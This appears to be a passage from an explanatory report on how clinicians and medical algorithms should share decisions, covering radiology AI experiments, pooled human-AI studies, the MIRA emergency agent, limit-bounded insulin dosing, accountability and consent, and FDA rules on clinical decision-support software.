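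If the assistant never asked, its best option would be to run only the legacy code, for an average payoff of 0.5. If either side knew both facts, it could run the code only in the two combinations with positive payoffs, for an average of 2. In this example, dividing the decision gains most of what sharing both facts would, while putting the less informed side in charge of everything gives a much lower payoff.

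The person also learns something from being asked. She knows that the assistant runs legacy code without asking, so when it asks, she can conclude that the code is modern. A doctor could similarly learn something when an algorithm refers a patient to her. Garber and colleagues prove that in a variant of the game where the person ignores what the assistant's choice reveals, giving her more information can make the results worse, which is another exception to the idea that extra evidence never does harm.

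Their general results give conditions for putting one side in charge. If the doctor's observations make the algorithm's redundant, she can make every decision with no loss. Likewise, the algorithm can make every decision if its observations make hers redundant. The deciding side's information can be incomplete, as long as the other side has nothing to add. And if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can decide alone.

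Applied literally to medicine, the condition about communication favors the algorithm, because a doctor can type "both parents healthy at 85" into a form, but no laboratory can communicate a whole genome to a doctor. But complete communication isn't always needed to avoid a loss. In the first odds example, a single number was all the doctor needed to know about the genome. The doctor also can't always put what she has noticed into words.

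The model also assumes that both sides know how the payoffs depend on every combination of facts. For a genome and a bedside finding, that would include knowing how much the two overlap. Without that information, either the doctor or the algorithm could choose wrongly in the odds example.

Another result counts against the rule that an algorithm should consult a doctor more often when she is better informed. Garber and colleagues describe a second game, in which an assistant can ask a person before running either of two types of code, and the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the person knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should ask about both types, and the average payoff is 1. If she knows the full number, she can permit the second type on version 1.1, so the assistant should ask only about that type and run the first without asking. The average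 payoff rises to 1.33, although running the first type without asking sometimes turns out badly.

### When the aims differ

The assistant and the person in these games receive the same payoffs. In a hospital, a developer or administrator chooses the risk above which an algorithm treats, and the patient might have chosen a different threshold. In another invented example, 1,000 patients want treatment only if their risk is above 25%, with benefits and harms counted as before. Each patient's estimated risk is 10% until the algorithm uses their genomes to divide them into three groups.

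| Risk shown by the genome | People | Sick people | Net value of treating the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 40 | +60 |
| 15% | 300 | 45 | −120 |
| 2.5% | 600 | 15 | −540 |

Without the genomes, a doctor would treat nobody, for a net value of 0. An algorithm that treats patients with a risk above 20% would treat only the group with a 40% risk, for a net value of 60. Its threshold differs from the patients' own, but both lead to the same decisions because no patient's risk falls between them. If a developer who feared lawsuits over missed cases set the threshold at 10%, the algorithm would also treat the group with a 15% risk. The net value would then be −60, so the patients would be better off with a doctor who never saw their genomes.

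Whether to hand over the decision therefore depends on how much better the algorithm can sort patients by risk and how much it harms those whose risk lies between its threshold and their own. Handing over the decision can be worthwhile if the algorithm is much better informed and its aims are close to the patients'.

The laboratory could instead report each patient's risk to the doctor and let her apply the patient's threshold. She would then treat only the 100 people with a 40% risk and gain the same 60, without giving up the decision. A developer who wanted more people treated could defeat this by inflating the reported risks, but the hospital could find out by checking the calibration. If the developer reported 15% risks as 30%, only half as many people as predicted would turn out to be sick.

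Reporting the risk to the doctor may not be enough if she lacks the time to read it or regularly adjusts it in the wrong direction. In those cases, patients might still gain from an algorithm that acted on its own prediction with a suitable threshold. The comparison also assumes that the doctor would have the same information whoever decides. She knows about the patient's parents only because she asked, and she would have less reason to ask if the algorithm decided without her answer.

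## Ways to divide the decision, and what tests of them found

How a hospital divides a decision between a clinician and an algorithm can change what anyone learns about the patient. The four arrangements below differ in whose choice takes effect if nobody objects, and in how information that only one of them has is used in that choice.

| Arrangement | Who acts by default | How the clinician's information enters | How the algorithm's information enters |
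|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician observes and the algorithm combines | The algorithm | As an input, if somebody can rate it or type it in | In full |
| The algorithm advises and the clinician decides | The clinician | In full | As a number or recommendation that the clinician has to weigh |
| Each case goes to one or the other | Whichever receives the case | Only in the clinician's cases | In the algorithm's cases, and in sorting the cases |
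| The algorithm acts within limits | The algorithm, inside the limits | Beforehand, through the limits | In every action it takes |

In the diabetes example, the doctor could rate her suspicion and have a program combine that rating with the genetic score, or she could receive the score and decide for herself. The laboratory could send her only the cases with middling scores. Or she could let a program order blood tests on its own but never stop the insulin.

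In Einhorn's study, the observations pathologists recorded predicted survival, but their overall ratings did not. This is evidence for having an algorithm combine what clinicians observe. Most approved medical AI instead advises a clinician, who makes the decision, and a large experiment in radiology has tested how well that works.

### Radiologists with and without AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Depending on the reading, the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities for various conditions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a neural network called CheXpert, used only the X-ray, so the history gave the radiologists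 information that the AI lacked.

Radiologists differ greatly in skill, so each worked with and without the AI. Most read different cases under each of the four conditions. A group of 33 read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget what they had seen. Another 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists how likely each condition was and counted it as present if their average estimate exceeded 50%. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with those specialists, who could be wrong. The main results concern two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

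The history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the specialists' verdicts. The AI's predictions made no significant difference on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, since seeing them narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%.

The average effect included both gains and losses. Seeing the prediction helped radiologists when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, but made their readings worse when it gave an intermediate one. It also helped radiologists who were unsure without the AI, and worsened the readings of those who were already confident that nothing was there. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit, so a hospital couldn't decide who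 should use the AI by seniority alone.

The benefit of the history supports involving a person who knows more than the algorithm. But all of this history was in the record, so a later algorithm might well receive it, although the researchers explain that privacy rules and the work of removing identifying details make such text hard to collect for training. The experiment doesn't measure what a doctor learns by looking at the patient.

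### Two mistakes in combining evidence

To find out why good predictions didn't help, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' probabilities with what correct reasoning would have produced. They described each radiologist's reasoning with an equation:

log(new odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(own odds)

If a radiologist combined the evidence correctly, b and d would both equal 1, and she would use the likelihood ratio that applied given what she had already seen in the X-ray. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

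Suppose 10% of patients have a cloudy area in the lungs. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates the chance at 50%, and then the AI reports 30%. Compared with the 10% starting point, the AI's figure raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. With a weight of 0.26, that ratio shrinks to 1.4, which raises her odds from 1:1 to 1.4:1, or a 59% chance. But the AI's lower estimate was based on the same faint shadow, so the right answer probably lies between 30% and 50%, and she should have lowered her estimate instead of raising it.

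These figures are invented, but the radiologists did tend to raise their probabilities when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, where correct reasoning would on average have lowered them. Giving the AI too little weight can't cause this error on its own, because it only makes a radiologist adjust too little in the right direction. The researchers prove that if she weighs her own evidence correctly and this is her only mistake, seeing the AI's prediction will never make her decision worse. The harm comes from treating the AI's evidence and her own as separate when they overlap.

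The doctor who counted a patient's healthy parents as separate evidence from his genome made the same mistake. Her position is harder than the radiologist's, because the radiologist can see the image the AI used.

### Giving each case to one side

Allowing for the cost of radiologists' time, Agarwal and colleagues then worked out whether cases at each level of the AI's prediction should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who saw the prediction. They concluded that most cases should go to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone. When the AI is confident, a radiologist may add too little to justify the time. When it is unsure, seeing its prediction tends to make the radiologist less accurate.

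This recommendation depends on the mistakes the radiologists made in combining the evidence. Without those mistakes, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI assistance. Better training might prevent them, but it would have to do more than the experiment's training, which included a video, written instructions and 50 example cases with the AI's output.

The recommendation also suits X-rays better than genomes. A radiologist who works without the AI's prediction can still look at the X-ray. But if a laboratory withheld a genome result from a doctor, she would lose everything the genome showed, which could easily do more harm than the mistakes she might make with the result.

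A formula could instead combine the AI's prediction with the radiologist's. The researchers fitted one, using the probability a radiologist had given with the history but without the AI. It had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs of patients fell from 15% to 12%. They fitted and tested the formula on the same cases, so these results may overstate its accuracy. A radiologist who knew that a formula would discount her opinion might also exaggerate, reporting 95% when she believed 70%. The researchers leave that problem for future work.

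### Groups an algorithm cannot tell apart

A formula of this kind uses the clinician's opinion about every patient. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) proposes using that opinion only for the kinds of patients where it improves the prediction. The method has four steps.

1. Choose the set of algorithms that a hospital could realistically use.
2. Divide patients into groups within which none of those algorithms can usefully tell one patient from another.
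3. Check, using past patients, whether clinicians' judgments predict the outcome within each group.
4. Adjust the prediction for the clinician's judgment in the groups where it helps, and ignore it in the others.

Formally, the second step requires that, for every algorithm in the set, the covariance between its prediction f(X) and the outcome Y within the group be no larger than some small number α. Here X is a patient's recorded data, and covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The swap test described earlier needed pairs of patients with nearly identical data, but here the patients only have to look alike to the algorithms.

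The researchers applied the method to 500 chest X-rays and eight algorithms that had done well in a public competition. The task was to recognize atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. On the full set, three radiologists were about as accurate as the algorithms. All eight algorithms diagnosed atelectasis in 148 patients. The published rates imply the following counts for one of the radiologists.

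| Radiologist's answer | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Share with a collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 89 | 24 | 79% |
| No | 17 | 18 | 49% |
| All 148 patients | 106 | 42 | 72% |

The algorithms' answers can't separate these patients, so the best prediction without the radiologist is a 72% risk for all of them. Her answer splits the group into one part with a 79% risk and another with a 49% risk. That reduces the average squared error by about 8%, from 0.203 to 0.187. Alur and colleagues prove that the reduction is at least four times the square of the covariance between the clinician's judgment and the outcome, minus 2α. Here that minimum is about 0.012, and the actual reduction is 0.016.

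Even so, the radiologist shouldn't simply overrule the algorithms whenever she disagrees. She said "no" for 35 of the 148 patients and was right about 18 of them, so overall she was right about 107 patients and the algorithms about 106. Her opinion is more useful for adjusting the estimated risk, which was about 49% (17 of 35) when she said "no". If treatment were worthwhile only above a 60% risk, those 35 patients should go without it. If the threshold were 25%, all 148 should be treated whatever she said.

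These radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no information that the algorithms lacked, but they read the same image differently from the algorithms. Five other radiologists also set the standard by majority vote, and people may share reading habits that an algorithm doesn't have.

### Sorting emergency patients

Emergency doctors do have extra information, because they can examine the patient. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, applied the same method to the swap test's 3,617 patients with internal bleeding. They considered every decision tree with at most three yes-or-no questions in a row about the nine recorded facts or the Glasgow-Blatchford score. They used 2,893 of the patients to form seven groups that no such tree could usefully divide further, and kept the other 724 for testing.

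The doctors' decisions still seemed to predict outcomes within the groups, most clearly in one of them. But using those decisions in every group reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a drop that could easily be due to chance. As in the swap test, the decisions could provide little information where doctors admitted nearly everyone.

The researchers then considered rules that assign each of the seven groups one of three options: admit everyone, send everyone home, or leave the choice to the doctor. There are 2,187 such rules. The table gives results per 1,000 patients for two of them, assuming that 420 patients would have a bad outcome, the same rate as in the full data.

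| Who decides | Share of decisions automated | Bad outcomes among patients sent home | Unneeded admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, for everyone | 0% | About 1 | About 447 |
| The algorithm for the highest-risk group, doctors for the rest | 7.6% | About 1 | About 447 |
| Doctors for one group, the algorithm for the rest | 86% | About 11 | About 311 |

Automating the highest-risk group changed no decisions, because the doctors already admitted everyone in it. The only benefit would be to ensure that a tired doctor didn't send one of those patients home. Automating 86% of decisions would avoid about 14 unneeded admissions for each additional bad outcome missed. Some people might accept that exchange, but the rule caught 97.4% of bad outcomes, below the 99% minimum that international guidelines set for such rules.

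The difference in missed cases comes from about seven of the 724 patients. The researchers also compared the rules on those same patients, so the rules that looked best may do worse on new patients.

### Pooled results

Other experiments, like the radiology one, have found little benefit from AI advice. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. According to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for doctors, working together improved results when the humans were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. This may be because people who are better at a task are also better at recognizing when to ignore advice about it.

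*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 clinical studies and found that AI could improve clinicians' performance, but the combination rarely got the full benefit of both. Clinicians gained more when they looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times by the physician Rajiva Gupta, gives figures from apparently the same analysis. Clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately.

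Both results can be true because they use different comparisons. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time, an AI 80%, and the doctor with the AI 77%. The doctor with the AI is seven points more accurate than the doctor alone, but three points less accurate than the AI alone. A hospital that must have a doctor decide should buy the AI, but one that is free to choose would need to know whether the doctor's part in the decision had some value that the accuracy figures left out.

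The pooled figures combine studies in which clinicians had extra information with studies in which they had none. When both sides read the same image or written case, the clinician has no extra information to contribute, so it isn't surprising that a more accurate AI does better alone. epocrates cites one such comparison, in which GPT-4 had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning and physicians who could use it scored 76%. Like DeepRare's contest with five physicians, this comparison mainly tested how well each side weighed evidence.

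Reviews of newer work are no more decisive. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with a language model didn't always outperform the model alone, and described the evidence as preliminary. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that AI assistance sometimes improves decisions and sometimes doesn't, often for unclear reasons. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues) reviewed 140 studies and found most of the evidence in diagnostic interpretation. Few of the studies tracked patient outcomes.

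In a 2026 trial in Kenya, AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure, according to Hindustan Times. The clinicians were treating real patients, so they presumably knew things that the AI did not. A better diagnosis may not help a patient who can't afford the drug or who would have recovered anyway. The trial may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

### MIRA and its simulated patients

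In June 2026, *Nature* published a test of MIRA, a more independent system that Jakob Kather's team in Dresden developed. MIRA works inside an electronic health record. It questions the patient, orders tests, reaches a diagnosis and chooses treatment. According to Nature Asia, it can choose from more than 85,000 options when ordering tests and taking other steps.

The test used records of more than 500 real emergency cases, covering eight diagnoses. On 311 of them, MIRA gave the right diagnosis 87.8% of the time and physicians did 78.1% of the time, a difference of about 30 patients. (NDTV reports 87.1% for MIRA and says the physicians reviewed the same cases.) MIRA ran on language models from 2024, so a system built on newer ones might do better.

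However, a second program played the patient, and its answers matched the histories in the clinical notes. The Next Web points out that these simulated patients existed only as text. Neither MIRA nor the physicians could therefore use clinical information that nobody had written down, such as that a patient was gray and sweating. The test is good evidence that MIRA uses a record better than those physicians did, at least for eight diagnoses, but it does not show whether examining the patients would have closed the gap.

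MIRA also depended on the clinicians who had treated the real patients, because the simulated patient could repeat only what they had asked about and recorded. In a real emergency room, MIRA would have to get that history itself from people who might be confused, frightened or in pain.

TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) calls the system a "co-pilot", which suggests that a doctor would supervise it, but it compared MIRA alone with physicians. It therefore doesn't show how the two would perform together, and the pooled studies give little reason to assume that adding a doctor would raise MIRA's 87.8%.

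### Reviewing an answer one cannot check

The usual justification for supervision, that a doctor will catch the system's mistakes, requires her to recognize them. Suppose an algorithm answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. A doctor who can't check its answers, and has no information of her own, overrules it in 10 cases out of 100. If her choices are unrelated to where the errors are, she will on average reverse nine right answers and correct one wrong one, lowering accuracy from 90% to 82%. In general, if the algorithm's accuracy is a and she overrules a share r of its answers at random, accuracy becomes a − r(2a − 1) on average.

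If the clinician never overrules the algorithm, accuracy stays at 90% and the review wastes her time. As in Grove and Meehl's argument about disagreements, she improves accuracy only if most of the answers she overrules are wrong, although only one answer in ten is wrong overall. She needs a way to find the errors, such as an independent test or a fact the algorithm lacks.

The opposite mistake is over-reliance, which means following an algorithm when the doctor's own private information should have prevailed. Some of the harm in the radiology experiment looks like over-reliance, because radiologists who had been confident that a condition was absent became less accurate after seeing the AI's prediction. Yet on average the same radiologists gave the AI too little weight. epocrates reports that three-quarters of studies on algorithmic advice found aversion to it, most strongly among experts.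 A general instruction to trust the algorithm more, or less, would therefore improve some decisions and make others worse.

Checking can also fail even when a doctor could in principle do it. In the studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, language models improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36%. A doctor who knows the patient could catch many of these errors by reading carefully, but that takes some of the time the software was meant to save. According to epocrates, regular use of AI may erode the skills that supervision depends on. If doctors stop forming their own opinion before reading the algorithm's, they have nothing to compare it with.

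For a genome result, a hospital could ask the doctor specific questions instead of asking her to approve the result. It could ask whether the patient has had a bone marrow transplant, or whether researchers tested the score on people of his ancestry. If the output names a single variant, the hospital could ask whether a second test confirms that variant.

### Acting within limits

A clinician can also set limits before the algorithm acts. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared UpDoc, a system that gives adults with type 2 diabetes instructions on how much insulin to take. According to Hindustan Times, clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system can withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help.

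For example, suppose a doctor sets a patient's target for morning blood sugar at 80 to 130 milligrams per deciliter, allows insulin dose changes of two units at a time, and caps the dose at 40 units. The patient is taking 20 units and his readings are 162, 155 and 160, so the system raises his dose to 22. If a later reading is 62, which is dangerously low, the system stops giving doses and prompts him to call the clinic. The doctor does not approve the individual steps, so within these limits the algorithm makes the final decision, although the patient can refuse to follow it.

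The doctor can use information the algorithm lacks when she sets the limits. If she knows that this man lives alone and once fainted from low blood sugar, she can set a higher target and a lower cap without having to encode her reasons for the algorithm. But she has to know these things in advance. If he catches a stomach bug and stops eating, his usual dose could be too high, and the limits will protect him only if the system prompts him to report his meals or he thinks to call.

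Clearance allows a company to sell a system, but it doesn't show that patients do better than they would with a doctor adjusting each dose. Insulin dosing also suits this arrangement unusually well because anyone can read blood sugar measurements. A poor dose shows up in the next few readings, usually in time to correct it, whereas a wrong diagnosis from a genetic score might go unnoticed for years.

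Limits can still be useful when nobody can examine the data, because they restrict what the algorithm may do rather than how it reaches its conclusion. The doctor of the woman with diabetes couldn't judge a calculation over her whole genome, but she could decide which mistakes would be tolerable. An unnecessary blood test does little harm, and a laboratory can resume gene tests it cancelled too early, but stopping insulin in someone with type 1 diabetes can kill her within days. The doctor could let the algorithm order or cancel tests by itself, but require a person's agreement and a new measurement of how much insulin the woman's body still makes before anybody changed her treatment.

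## Values, accountability and the law

Requiring a person's agreement before stopping a patient's insulin makes sense if that person might catch a mistake. Some writers would keep the requirement even if the algorithm had more information than any doctor, because treatment also depends on what the patient wants and on who will answer for the result. Regulators have adopted parts of these arguments, though they often ask only that a person be able to step in.

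### What a probability leaves open

James Weinstein and Ogan Gurel, both physicians, describe in the Los Angeles Times a retired teacher whose heart rhythm an AI symptom checker had flagged as abnormal. The program favored an invasive procedure, and the teacher arrived frightened and convinced that there was only one correct course. Conversation revealed that the teacher mainly wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to travel to see grandchildren. Medication and monitoring suited those aims better, and good evidence supported them. Weinstein and Gurel think the program lacked information about what mattered to the teacher, and they don't claim that it made a medical error.

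Two patients with the same prognosis can need different treatments. In a hypothetical case, a procedure controls symptoms in 75 of 100 patients but takes four weeks to recover from, while a drug controls them in 55 and requires no recovery. One patient would accept a success rate two percentage points lower for each week of recovery she avoided. For her, the procedure is worth 75 − 8 = 67, more than the drug's 55. Another patient would accept a rate eight points lower for each week, so for him the procedure is worth only 75 − 32 = 43. A doctor could not tell from any amount of genome data which of these patients she was treating.

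Weinstein and Gurel say that roughly a quarter of US health spending involves decisions in which preferences meaningfully affect outcomes. One of their examples is the choice between surgery, radiation and careful monitoring for low-risk prostate cancer. Weinstein works for Microsoft, which develops AI systems, so he is unlikely to oppose the technology.

Their argument supports the patient's authority more than the clinician's. A doctor also has to ask to learn the teacher's aims, and Weinstein and Gurel complain that preferences are ignored "by people or by algorithms". A doctor who never asked would have no better claim than the program to choose between the procedure and the drug. If the patient is unconscious or confused, somebody else has to judge what he would have wanted, and his family may be better at that than a doctor who has just met him.

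### Giving preferences to the algorithm

A program can ask "What matters most to you?" and use the answer in a calculation like the one above, so Weinstein and Gurel go too far when they describe it as a question that AI can't address. The Dutch birth forecasts improved greatly when the models used people's answers about their intentions.

Getting a reliable answer is harder, because few people have already decided how many percentage points of success a week in bed is worth. When Weinstein and Gurel put the question to a friend who was considering surgery, the friend paused for a long time. People may work out their answer while talking, and it may depend on the wording of the question or whom they met that morning. Doctors face the same difficulty. To learn whether a conversation with a doctor brings out preferences better than one with a program, researchers could randomly assign patients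 to one or the other and ask a year later whether they regretted their choice.

Even a program that was good at asking about preferences would need the patient's agreement to what it proposed. People often discover an objection only when they hear a concrete plan. The teacher might not mention a fear of anesthesia until somebody suggested an operation. Preferences typed in beforehand can therefore improve a recommendation, but they don't replace the patient's right to reject it.

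Any strong views the woman with diabetes has about injections should affect what she does about the estimated probability that she has type 1, but not the estimate itself. Given the same 70% estimate, one woman might want to pay for further tests in the hope of stopping insulin, while another might prefer to stay on it and not think about the question further.

### Answering for the outcome

In a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, summarized by UVA Research News, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman give the clinician a role that doesn't depend on knowing more than the algorithm. They point out that trials and guidelines reflect the populations researchers studied, but real patients often have several illnesses, difficult circumstances, or goals that the trial didn't measure. They argue that departing from the technically correct answer is therefore often good medicine, "and someone must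 answer for that deviation".

They also think that a clinician who will be held to account for a decision weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", and that one who expects to see the patient again considers which choices would preserve their relationship if things went badly.

That second claim, about behavior, could be wrong in some cases, because a stake in the outcome helps the patient only if it rewards what is good for the patient. Fear of blame can make a doctor more careful with a frail patient, but it can also lead her to order a scan that mainly protects her from a lawsuit. The developer in the earlier example also had a stake, and set a low treatment threshold for fear of missed cases, which left patients worse off.

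The claim that somebody must be accountable is harder to dismiss, because a harmed patient may want an explanation, an apology, compensation, and some assurance that it won't happen again. An algorithm can't feel shame or lose a license. But the accountable person or organization need not be the doctor at the bedside. A company can pay compensation, and a hospital can investigate a mistake and withdraw the program that caused it. Parsons and Rodman give a good reason to hold a human accountable, but they would need a further argument to show that this person must approve each decision.

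### Blame without control

Suppose a laboratory's algorithm adds up a million variants and reports a 40% risk, and a hospital requires a doctor's signature before treatment starts. The doctor has no information of her own to add and no way to test the figure. If the score is badly calibrated and the treatment harms the patient, the hospital can point to her signature, even though she could not have found the error.

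In this arrangement, the doctor's signature means there is someone to blame, but it doesn't make the patient any safer and could make patients less safe. The developer could have tested the score on more people of the patient's ancestry, and the hospital could have refused to buy it until the developer did. Both have less reason to act if a doctor will take the blame.

Parsons and Rodman partly anticipate this objection. In their view, clinicians own a decision only if they have thought it through themselves and will be affected by how it turns out. By that standard, a doctor who signs a number she can't examine doesn't own the prediction. She can still own the choice of treatment, because she can ask what the patient wants, consider the side effects, and check for a fact that would invalidate the result. It would be fairer to assign responsibility to whoever could have prevented the particular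 mistake:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The score was badly calibrated for people of the patient's ancestry | The developer, or the hospital that chose the score |
| The blood contained a transplant donor's DNA | Whoever should have asked about transplants |
| The treatment conflicted with the patient's aims | The clinician, if she didn't ask about them |
| A patient with a well-calibrated 10% risk became ill without treatment | Perhaps nobody |

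The case in the last row is the hardest for patients to accept. If a hundred people each have a 10% risk and sensibly decline treatment, about ten will become ill even if nobody made a mistake. Those who do are still owed an explanation of how the decision was made. Pozzi and colleagues link accountability to the ability to reconstruct the reasons for a course of treatment, which is difficult if the only available reason is that the algorithm recommended it.

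### What a patient can agree to

Patients ordinarily have to consent to treatment, and consent requires some understanding of what they are agreeing to. Pozzi and colleagues report that Bjerring and Busch favor deferring to a superior AI system but worry that doing so could lead to paternalism. If a doctor can't explain why the system recommends an operation, her patient can't examine the reasons and may feel that the only options are to obey or refuse.

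However, patients already consent to treatments that nobody can fully explain. A person can sensibly take a drug whose mechanism is uncertain if trials show what it does and how often it causes harm. A doctor can similarly tell a patient a good deal about an opaque prediction:

- which data the algorithm used, and which facts about the patient it didn't receive
- how often its predictions have proved right for similar people
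- what could happen if this one is wrong
- what the alternatives are, including waiting.

Weinstein and Gurel suggest that patients raise several of these points themselves by asking who the recommended option is "best" for, what the system doesn't know about them, and what would happen if they waited or chose differently. Patients could get useful answers to all of these questions without anyone tracing the algorithm's steps.

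A bare recommendation is harder to consent to than a prediction, because it may reflect somebody else's values. A patient who is told she has a 40% risk can decide for herself whether that is high enough to justify an operation. If she is told only that she should have the operation, she can't apply her own threshold unless the doctor can also explain what threshold the program used and whose preferences it reflected. An opaque model trained on past doctors' choices may reproduce their attitudes to risk, even if nobody wrote them down.

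Adding an explanation won't always help. Pozzi and colleagues cite research that casts doubt on whether explaining AI outputs improves users' understanding, and indications that explanations can give a false sense of justification. A patient who hears a plausible story about three of her genes might feel better informed but be more easily misled than one who hears only an error rate.

Consent can also cover a series of decisions. A man who lets a program adjust his insulin within agreed limits doesn't approve each dose, but he can understand the arrangement and end it. Under the argument from consent, an algorithm may therefore act by default, provided the patient knows it is doing so and can stop it.

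### US rules on decision-support software

Federal device law in the United States addresses the final decision indirectly. It exempts some software from regulation as a medical device, partly on the ground that a professional can judge the software's advice for herself. Congress created this exemption in 2016. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reissued on January 29, 2026, sets out how the agency interprets it. The guidance isn't legally binding, but developers can use it to see which products the FDA intends to oversee.

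To escape regulation as a device, a piece of decision-support software must meet all four of these criteria, given here in simplified form.

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or offers recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing her judgment.
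4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

Software that fails even one of the criteria for exemption is a device, and its developer may need the FDA's clearance or approval to sell it. The agency can then demand evidence of safety and effectiveness instead of leaving the professional to judge the program. Being classed as a device doesn't make the software illegal or settle whether a doctor or the program makes the final decision.

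The FDA interprets "pattern" to mean multiple, sequential or repeated measurements. It counts DNA sequences as patterns, along with files that list a person's differences from a reference sequence. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. Five successive intervals between heartbeats also form a pattern, although anyone can read five numbers in seconds. The legal category therefore includes whole genomes, but it does not depend on whether a person could examine the data.

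Adding genome data can bring an otherwise exempt program under FDA oversight. The FDA gives the example of software that predicts a patient's risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency doesn't intend to regulate that program as long as it meets the other requirements, but will treat it as a device that needs oversight if the developer adds genetic variants whose relevance to the prediction isn't established.

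Software can still be exempt when it uses a single genetic result that is already in the record. For example, it can suggest more frequent screening based on a patient's BRCA1 status (whether she carries a variant in a gene linked to breast cancer), her family history and earlier mammograms. It can also list approved drugs that match a lung tumor's mutation after a professional enters the mutation from an FDA-authorized test. In both cases, another test has already turned the sequence into a finding that doctors can discuss.

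### What counts as an independent review

Meeting the fourth criterion doesn't require a doctor to retrace the calculation. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data they used to build it, and how it performed in validation studies. The output should also tell the doctor about missing or unexpected data for her patient. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?*, the January revision softened these demands, so that the summary of the method need only be "sufficient for the intended HCP user to understand the basis" of the recommendation. (HCP stands for health care professional.)

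Much of this information describes the program's track record. A doctor could use it to see that the program had been tested on too few people like her patient, but not that it had misread this patient's data. The FDA also expects the professional to understand what the inputs mean, which is difficult with a model built on thousands of unfamiliar measurements.

In one of the agency's examples, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the doctor has enough time and training to assess the evidence. But the developer hasn't adequately disclosed which information the program takes from the record, whether the training and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The program is therefore a device. A developer could supply all of this withheld information.

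The FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It also thinks urgency worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions. The agency thus recognizes that a doctor may have authority over a decision without a realistic chance to exercise it.

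### A variant finder and a tumor classifier

Suppose one company sells a program like Exomiser to help doctors diagnose rare diseases, and another sells a methylation classifier for brain tumors. The guidance has no methylation example, so the last column is an inference from its general rules.

| Criterion | Variant finder | Methylation classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Fails, because a file of variants is a pattern | Almost certainly fails, because it analyzes laboratory measurements of tumor DNA |
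| Uses medical information | Fails for the variants, though symptom terms would qualify | Probably fails |
| Supports the professional's judgment | Probably passes if it offers a ranked list | Doubtful, because it names a specific tumor class |
| Allows independent review | Possibly passes, if the developer explains the ranking and the evidence | Doubtful, because few doctors could interpret the inputs |

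The first criterion alone would make both programs devices. The variant finder's developer couldn't avoid regulation by providing excellent explanations or by pointing out that a laboratory can check the top candidate. The FDA gives a closely related example of a device, software that reads a variant file and recommends approved treatments.

This approach is stricter than the argument about checkable outputs would suggest, since a wrong candidate does little harm if a doctor tests it before acting. But the first criterion has a practical justification. A doctor can test only the candidates on the list, so overseeing the whole search could catch faults that reviewing its results would miss.

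DeepRare can work from symptoms alone or from symptoms and an exome, and whether it qualifies for the exemption may depend on which it uses. A version that suggested possible diagnoses from symptoms alone could qualify if it met the other criteria, but one that also analyzed the exome would fail the first criterion. Different rules may also apply to a laboratory that runs such software only as part of its own test.

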